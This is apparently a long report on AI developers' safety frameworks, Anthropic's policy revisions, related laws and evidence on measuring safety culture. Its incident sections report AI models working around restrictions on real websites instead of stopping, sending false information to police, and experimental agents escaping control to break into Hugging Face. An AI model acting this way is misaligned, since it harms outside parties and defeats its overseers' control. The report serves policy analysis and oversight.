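Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors continued. The company said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act, at a time when politicians were more interested in competitiveness.

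The later safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it had rejected defining level 4 loosely enough to comply easily, because that would undermine the policy's intent. Such a definition would have made compliance a box-ticking exercise, so the company deserves some credit for openly removing the promise instead.

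Anthropic's deeper argument is that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic gave up the promise based on a forecast of this situation, which it admits in its current policy "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it leads the field with a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and expects it will often lack the information to tell.

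The changelog shows what the company loosened and what it added:

| Version | Loosened or narrowed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| **2.0** (October 2024) | Less frequent testing. A level of autonomy that had triggered stricter safeguards now triggers more tests. | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and wider duties for the officer |
| **2.1** (March 2025) | No commitment to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programs |
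| **2.2** (May 2025) | Less protection against insiders | Nothing |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | No unilateral commitment to pause | Published safety goals, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review in some cases |
| **3.2** (April 2026) | Nothing | The trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers. |
| **3.4** (July 2026) | Fewer employees are sure to see the full risk reports. | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version. |

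On the whole, Anthropic has strengthened its duties to report and explain, but weakened the rules that could stop it from training or releasing a model. Outsiders now learn more about its risks but have fewer commitments they can hold it to.

The July change is a direct effect of growth. Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version, citing "the company's ongoing growth" as a reason for keeping sensitive material in fewer hands. That minimum is less than 4% of a company of more than 5,000 people. A large company has good reason to guard its secrets, but the policy also relies on staff who see the complete reports to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer people may now be able to object.

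Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated AI research especially often. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached an older, lower threshold, set at the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The current policy has no such threshold, though a new one for misaligned systems covers part of the same danger. Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in April and again in July, when it specified that AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count. The wording matters because the remaining commitments to delay apply only to models above this higher threshold.

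Anthropic has met at least three of the goals it published in February. It reports that by April it had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The third, more demanding goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. Anthropic graded itself, but it had set the deadline and the standard of comparison beforehand. Nonbinding goals can evidently lead a company to complete safety work, at least when that work doesn't delay a product.

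### Actions nobody intended

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, with some of the sites belonging to US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, a model that encountered a restriction worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

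The company responded firmly once it knew of a problem, but it was slow to find out. Fortune and The Business Times reported that, in one case in July, a model sent false information to a police department. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". OpenAI had a similar problem when its agents got into Australian government data.

The Responsible Scaling Policy could hardly have prevented this, because its thresholds concern catastrophic abilities and the model in the police case was one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Anthropic had set a more relevant goal in February, which was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior, including by its own models. The company had therefore recognized months earlier that it couldn't see enough of what its models were doing, which limits the usefulness of any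 commitment to act on danger.

### The critics and the November pause

On November 18 critics published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. They said more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy. Few of them have probably seen how Anthropic makes decisions, but outsiders can see the contradiction they describe.

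Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making competitors copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But competitors that copy a promise because the leader made it may also feel free to drop it when the leader does.

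In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took a position between the two, crediting the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". He argued that Anthropic looks good if safety mainly requires caring about the problem and running things well, but that every developer's prospects look grim if the technical problems are much harder than that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that Amodei asserts the more hopeful view without arguing for it.

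When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

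Amodei called the company's actions voluntary. Anthropic therefore held back its models nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which weakens the arguments that the February revision showed it was unwilling to stop and that restraint depends on a written rule. Public criticism, the founders' beliefs and the policy itself are all possible causes of this restraint. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish article written by AI, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month.

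Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so the pause was less of a sacrifice than it might seem. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic could end it whenever it chose, whereas the old policy would have required it to put particular safeguards in place before continuing.

### Grading the frameworks

Comparing developers shows how unusual Anthropic's written commitments are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if the treatment was exemplary. Saying it "may" do something earned less than a firm commitment. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying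 risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, before it dropped the pause. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%. The gap between that company and the median was widest in governance, where developers could copy risk officers and audits from banks or nuclear plants. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated officer, and no other company got more than 25%.

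Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chip company NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for interviewing engineers about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50%, largely for mandatory information security training, which is only a small part of safety culture.

Scores for speak-up culture, meaning how well a company protects staff who report problems, were more divided. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%, while Microsoft and xAI got 75%. Most of the other eight scored 10% or lower. OpenAI received 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but did not promise in its framework to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, sends complaints about the responsible officer to a board member as well, and has promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety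 concerns. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so its high marks need some caution.)

The main limit of these scores is that they are based on documents rather than conduct. xAI, for example, scored well on reporting channels and fairly well on risk culture, but released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also don't measure whether a procedure is any good, since a company can earn marks for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high.

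The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index*, from 2026, covers more than frameworks, but its experts also thought that the fuller documents lacked force. Rankings can change when graders consider a wider range of practices. SaferAI, for example, placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the broader AI Lab Watch assessment gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. The *AI Safety Index* may also be biased, because the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticized Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself, as Techkoll notes.

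### Weak rules or young ones?

All twelve policies that METR compared include provisions for updating them. This is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write a permanent rule for testing AI models, and a company that could never correct a bad test would soon be running it only as a formality. But a developer that can change a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient isn't bound by it. The SUBSAFE requirements held because the managers who complained about them couldn't change them.

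The timing of a rule change can help show whether a company is learning or retreating. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after trying the shorter one for a year, and could point to rushed work as the reason, so that change looks like learning. It dropped its promise to pause without having tried pausing, as its models approached the levels where the pause might have applied. Anthropic would reply, correctly, that revising a promise early is more honest than breaking it later, but this doesn't show that the promise was a bad one.

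A company that is learning should also find that some of its limits were too lax. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and it gave the trust new powers over outside review in 2026. Tightening a limit in a way that delayed one of its own products would be stronger evidence of learning. A series of revisions that each removed an obstacle to the next launch would suggest that the rules were weak.

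How openly a company explains changes to its commitments is also useful evidence. Anthropic publishes a changelog and gave detailed reasons for version 3.0. SaferAI found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework without a clear justification, and that Google DeepMind had replaced the names of its review councils with "appropriate governance function". Still, Anthropic's staff are very good at writing explanations, and a good explanation shows only that a company can defend a change.

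It would help most to know whether anyone has ever refused a revision, so Anthropic could publish the proposals that its board rejected or the trust opposed. It could also require several months' notice before loosening a rule, so that nobody could relax a standard for a model already in testing. The delayed training run offers an earlier test. If the security work isn't finished by January and Anthropic waits longer, even though a competitor has just released something better, it will have held back under the kind of pressure it cited when it dropped the pause.

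## Do laws that require safety frameworks produce safety or only compliance?

AI developers wrote their first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily and could change them at any time. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union has comparable rules, and New York's are due to take effect in January 2027. Older laws of this kind, which made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, reduced pollution for several years. The AI laws are too new to judge by their results. So far they have led companies to write about more kinds of risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a cautious document for regulators and kept their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy.

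### Ordering a company to write its own plan

Lawmakers often regulate a hazard by requiring a particular method, such as a filter on every chimney. They can also set a result, such as a limit on smoke, and let companies decide how to achieve it. Under a third approach, which Coglianese and Lazer analyzed in *Management-Based Regulation*, the law orders a company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

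In their account, requiring a method works when companies are similar and the government knows what would work for all of them. Requiring a result works when inspectors can measure it. Management-based regulation is meant for hazards where neither condition holds. Meat plants are an example, because they differ from one another and an inspector can't see bacteria. US rules make each plant work out where contamination could enter, set limits at those points, and keep records showing that it met them.

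Laws that require safety frameworks seem to suit frontier AI, because developers train their models in different ways, the methods change within months, and measuring safety by counting catastrophes would mean waiting for them to happen. But a regulator who knows too little to prescribe a method may also know too little to recognize a bad plan. This matters less if a good plan pays for itself, since the company then has its own reason to write one. If a good plan would delay a profitable launch, someone other than the company has to check what it writes.

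### Did planning laws reduce pollution?

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws in 14 US states that required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals for reducing the risk. In Massachusetts, a plant had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out. Even so, releases of toxic chemicals fell about 30% more at plants covered by these laws than at comparable plants elsewhere, and the difference lasted about six years.

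The effect may have faded because plants made all the cheap improvements in their first few plans, in which case the laws had achieved most of what they could. Or managers may have started copying last year's plan, which would be only compliance. We can't tell which explanation is right from figures for total releases. The 30% is also uncertain, because plants reported their own releases and the states that passed such laws may have been pressing polluters in other ways.

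*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state and federal pollution prevention programs, also found strong evidence that these programs can affect toxic releases. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought such strategies deserved more use but doubted that the results would be large or reliable enough to make them the main method of environmental protection.

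AI developers probably have less to gain from planning than these factories did. A plant saves money by using less solvent, while a developer that spends another month on tests loses a month of sales. Regulators could also add up pounds of chemicals, but they have no similar total for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Outside checks may therefore matter more for AI, and there is evidence that they can change behavior. When California inspected randomly chosen workplaces, injuries there fell by about 9%.

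### When courts accept the paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how courts can come to accept the paperwork a law produces as evidence of compliance. US laws banned employment discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do. Employers responded by writing policies, appointing officers and setting up complaint procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers promoted these as the proper response, and most large employers eventually adopted them. Judges then began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked.

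In symbolic compliance, a company has the structures people associate with obeying the law, whether or not they achieve the law's purpose. This resembles decoupling, but Edelman added that courts and regulators can come to accept those structures as compliance even when they don't achieve that purpose, which lets companies help decide what the law means.

Edelman and her colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided. A written policy with a complaint procedure is strong evidence of reasonable care. Deferring to a procedure is sometimes justified, though, because some complaint procedures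 work well.

In discrimination law, employers' own practices took decades to become the legal standard. The AI laws make a company's own standard binding from the start, because they require the company to follow a framework it wrote itself.

### What the rules demand

| Rule | Main duties | Who checks the content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** (since January 2026) | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Nobody approves the framework. The attorney general can sue. | Up to $1 million per violation |
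| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue. | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
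| **White House accord** (September 2026) | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor, meet minimum standards for internal controls | Auditors hired by the companies | None in law, because the commitments are voluntary |

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model reaches one, how they use outside testers, how they protect models from theft, and how they make sure staff follow these procedures. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

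The company must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* noted before the bill passed. Staff must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and the company's directors must hear about those reports. INSAG raised the same issue about nuclear plants when it asked whether a junior employee's concern can reach the top. However, the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

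Before signing New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it much more like SB 53. Under the agreed version, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. A new state office will assess the largest developers and publish yearly reports, but it won't write the developers' limits for them.

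The European Union's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Its requirements are broad, and companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and in many cases they must bring in independent evaluators.

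To promote a "healthy risk culture", the code says leaders should explain the framework to staff, let people challenge decisions, and give those who assess risks enough independence to be unbiased. Another sign of such a culture, according to the code, is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Companies are therefore expected to measure safety climate, but the choice of questions matters a great deal. Nearly all of Boeing's staff knew how to report undue pressure, though many had experienced it. A company that asked only about reporting could satisfy a careless regulator even if such pressure were common.

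On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The safety teams will add little at companies that already have them, but the auditors could add a lot if they can publish bad results without losing the contract.

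The maximum fines under these rules differ enormously. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for a watchdog called the Midas Project, puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty is about the same share of that value as $1.40 is of a millionaire's wealth. Gallagher also cites reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $600 million for Anthropic.

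### One document for the law and another for ambition

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains what Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy". In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a *Frontier Governance Framework* designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

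Critics had worried that companies would promise less once their promises were enforceable, and these documents lend that worry some support. Gallagher described Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's legal document also leaves much open to interpretation. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, so it is unclear whether it covered the experimental agents that escaped in July 2026.

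But OpenAI's legal framework treats loss of control as a separate category of risk, which the Midas Project says the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework does not assess. The EU code requires signatories to consider this risk. In this case the law led OpenAI to formally recognize a serious risk, even if the company promised little about it.

It is also hard to blame the laws for every weaker promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but that commitment was in its voluntary policy, and the company cited its competitors and the difficulty of measuring risk. xAI and Google DeepMind softened some of their wording before California's requirements began. Even if Anthropic's commitment had been in the framework the law requires, the company could have removed it by publishing an explanation.

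Enforcement could distort how companies test their models as well as what they promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A legal penalty would add to this pressure. A company that rewrites a limit has to publish the change, but outsiders may never notice if it interprets an ambiguous test too generously.

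### Do lawyers take over?

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates the framework needs. Safety, security and compliance managers can propose changes, and important ones go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Lawyers therefore have a great deal of control over the document, but nothing in it transfers the testing itself to them. The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations about whether a model's risks are acceptable.

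Google moved safety staff closer to its lawyers when it put DeepMind's responsibility team in global affairs, but it described the transfer as part of a wider reorganization, not a response to regulation. A better measure of the laws' effect would be how much time researchers at these companies spend preparing documents for regulators. If that now takes a third of their week, the laws may have reduced the amount of safety research. None of the companies has published such a figure.

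Standard documents can save some of that time. METR (2025) offers a template, based mainly on the EU code, with sample wording and placeholders. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. A small developer could use the template to avoid paying lawyers to draft a framework from scratch, but the developer could also fill in a fair amount of it without learning anything about its model.

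### Arguments over wording

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it couldn't (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to test for that kind of independence.

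The later accusations concern missing risk tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that OpenAI had not assigned its new tiers to any major model released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published other evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, and these rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But they did not assess loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

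OpenAI may have a legal defense, because in the Frontier Governance Framework it says it will use the tiers where practicable and document its assessments, but doesn't clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. Even if that defense worked, readers would learn little from it about how dangerous Astra was. Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks give them a strong reason to word those frameworks carefully.

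Google had a similar dispute in February over an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material improvement, and the update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that evaluations of the earlier model applied, then added that it had run more. No independent body was responsible for settling either dispute before the model went on sale.

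### An incident outside the law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and accessed its data, but they did not physically harm anyone. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

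In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's proposed definition covers behavior that could defeat an outsider's security controls and expose confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly but would not cover the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police. Lawmakers who base rules on the most recent accident will keep missing different ones unless they also require companies to report other kinds of near misses.

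### California sues under older laws

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that many people share. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is in effect the view that growth dilutes safety culture.

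Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also says OpenAI broke its internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

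OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The number of disclosed incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the others were.

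The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organizations it named. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, though courts can reach much larger totals by counting the people a company misled. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the court orders Bonta wants, which could force it to change how it tests models and to give up profits. The case could also expose internal documents like those that showed Congress what Boeing's engineers had known about MCAS.

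So far, this is the opposite of what Edelman observed. Bonta used OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence that it had misled people, rather than accepting its safety policies as proof of good conduct. But the theory is mainly about what happens over decades, and no judge has ruled on this case. If OpenAI wins by pointing to the policies it had in place, that would be a clear example of symbolic compliance. If it loses because it described its safeguards too confidently, other companies' lawyers may advise them to say less about theirs.

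### Europe's inquiries

By mid-October the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the office can act. The AI Act exempts some research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the hacks happened during tests. But a company can hardly claim its research stayed in the laboratory if its agents broke into other companies' computers.

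On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could show whether European officials examine how people work as well as the framework itself. They could, for example, ask for the staff surveys mentioned in the code or the alerts that went unanswered. The public would learn very little from a finding that each company had submitted its documents on time.

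### A floor that competitors can't undercut

Supporters of these laws reply that a modest legal duty is worth more than an ambitious promise that a company can abandon. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, arguing that without such a requirement developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If every company has to publish test results, none loses customers by doing so. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the hope behind voluntary policies was that governments would eventually treat them as a floor for regulation.

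This argument works better for disclosure than for safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them set thresholds so high that no model reaches them. The EU code comes closer to setting a minimum level of safety because it tells companies which dangers to assess and often requires outside evaluators. A true minimum would require someone other than the companies to write the standards. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because AI is changing too fast for officials to know the best standard. An expert board could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would still need people who understand the newest models, and many of them work for the companies.

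The laws may help more by giving safety staff a stronger case when they disagree with colleagues. A researcher who wants another week of testing can say that skipping the test would break the law, and the company's lawyers have a reason to support her. Together they are harder for a manager to dismiss than a researcher who can only say she is worried.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at US companies and found that vague laws, combined with an active regulator, had increased the officers' influence. Executives didn't know exactly what would get them into trouble, so they needed an expert to advise them. Edelman had found that vague laws let employers define compliance for themselves, but an unpredictable enforcer makes it risky to rely on procedure alone. The privacy officers were leaders in their field describing their own importance, so they may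 have exaggerated it. Still, a regulator who sometimes asks what happened after a researcher raised an objection would probably give safety staff more influence than one who only collects safety frameworks.

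## How can a working safety process be told from paperwork?

The best evidence that a safety process works is that it changed a decision even though the change was costly for the company. Surveys of safety climate also help, because teams that say their employer takes safety seriously tend to have fewer injuries. But that link is modest, and it is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. To check whether a company's documents match its practice, an auditor or regulator has to talk to staff, watch them work, and compare the official account with records made for other reasons. Companies can fake most signs of a working process, though some are much harder to fake than others.

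### Do safety surveys predict accidents?

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, have compared climate surveys with accidents and injuries. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, looked at both groups and individuals. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterward. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, included newer studies but covered only individuals. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries:

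| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Results combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christian and colleagues** | A group's climate and its accidents, mostly measured together | 13 | −0.39 |
| **Christian and colleagues** | One person's view of the climate and accidents | 27 | −0.14 |
| **Beus and colleagues** | Past injuries and a group's later climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| **Beus and colleagues** | A group's climate and its later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
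| **Beus and colleagues** | Past injuries and one person's later view | 32 | −0.16 |
| **Jiang and colleagues** | One person's view and accidents, in either order | 47 | −0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In the results from Christian and colleagues, that share is about 15% for groups and 2% for individuals. One person's answers depend partly on mood and luck, which tend to cancel out when researchers average the answers of a whole team. A company can therefore use a survey to decide which sites to examine more closely, but not to predict which worker will be hurt next.

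Cheerful people might simply give cheerful answers to every question, including those about their own injuries. But Christian and colleagues found a stronger link for groups when the injury figures came from official records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21), so that can't be the whole explanation. (Only two of the group results used workers' own reports.)

The timing of the survey matters because injuries can change people's opinions. Someone who has just watched a colleague break an arm may reasonably conclude that the company is careless. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, and an earlier meta-analysis found the reverse. Jiang and colleagues found that the correlation between survey answers and accidents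 was about 0.13 closer to zero when the survey came before the accidents. Since the average correlation was only −0.14, one person's answers seem to be of very little use for predicting future accidents.

Beus and colleagues also reported that surveys predicted injuries less accurately when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. This is a particular problem for a company that doubles its staff every year, because 12 months after a survey more than half its staff will be new.

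### Why injury rates say little about disasters

Injury counts are unreliable even as a measure of injuries, because a low count may reflect workers' fear of reporting rather than a safe workplace. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus.

Disasters also tend to have different causes from everyday injuries. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested how well a survey could predict operating problems at nuclear plants. They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 US sites in 2010 and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in that year and the next.

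Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the following one. Most of the other measures also correlated significantly with the overall score in at least one of the two years. The workplace accident rate, which companies most often use to judge their safety, was the only measure that did not correlate significantly with the score in either year.

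The researchers tested many correlations, so a few probably arose by chance, and some of the measures depended on inspectors' judgment. Still, the study is better evidence about hazardous technology than a count of cuts and sprains. Staff gave more useful answers about what their managers and colleagues did than about their own responsibility for safety. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with statements about their own responsibility, and these answers had little connection with how the plant performed.

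There may be no catastrophes to count. Suppose an AI developer has released 30 models without a catastrophe, and assume that every launch carried the same independent risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per launch. Assuming equal risk is also optimistic, because newer models can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

### How nuclear assessors look past the survey

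The nuclear industry has the most experience checking safety culture directly. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes six years of assessments at US organizations that run reactors, process nuclear materials or clean up contaminated sites. The assessors combined a survey with private interviews of managers and group discussions among workers. In the industry's peer reviews, visiting teams that include staff from other plants also watch people work and read the plant's records.

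Each method makes up for a weakness in another. A survey can reach everyone anonymously, but it can't explain an odd result. Interviews can, though people choose their words carefully in front of a stranger. Observers see what a crew does when an alarm sounds, but the crew may act differently because it is being watched. Documents cover the time between visits, but only include what someone recorded.

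Suppose 90% of staff at a plant say they would report a problem. An assessor could pick ten reports from last year and follow each one to the end, asking who read it, what changed, and whether the person who filed it got an answer. If six of the ten were never acted on or answered, the 90% shows only that staff intend to report problems.

These assessments can also turn into paperwork. Aubrey Daniels' *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, a consultancy guide, describes a formal assessment every two years as standard. It warns against relying too much on surveys and against assessments that lead to no plan for changing behavior. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a survey scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between plant groups that should have differed.

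Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department whose survey results suggested a problem with its safety culture. The department used the survey to start an inquiry into its own work, and that response may be better evidence about the department than its score was.

No one knows how many accidents the US nuclear industry's peer reviews have prevented, because every plant takes part and researchers have no comparison group.

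### Six signs and the evidence for them

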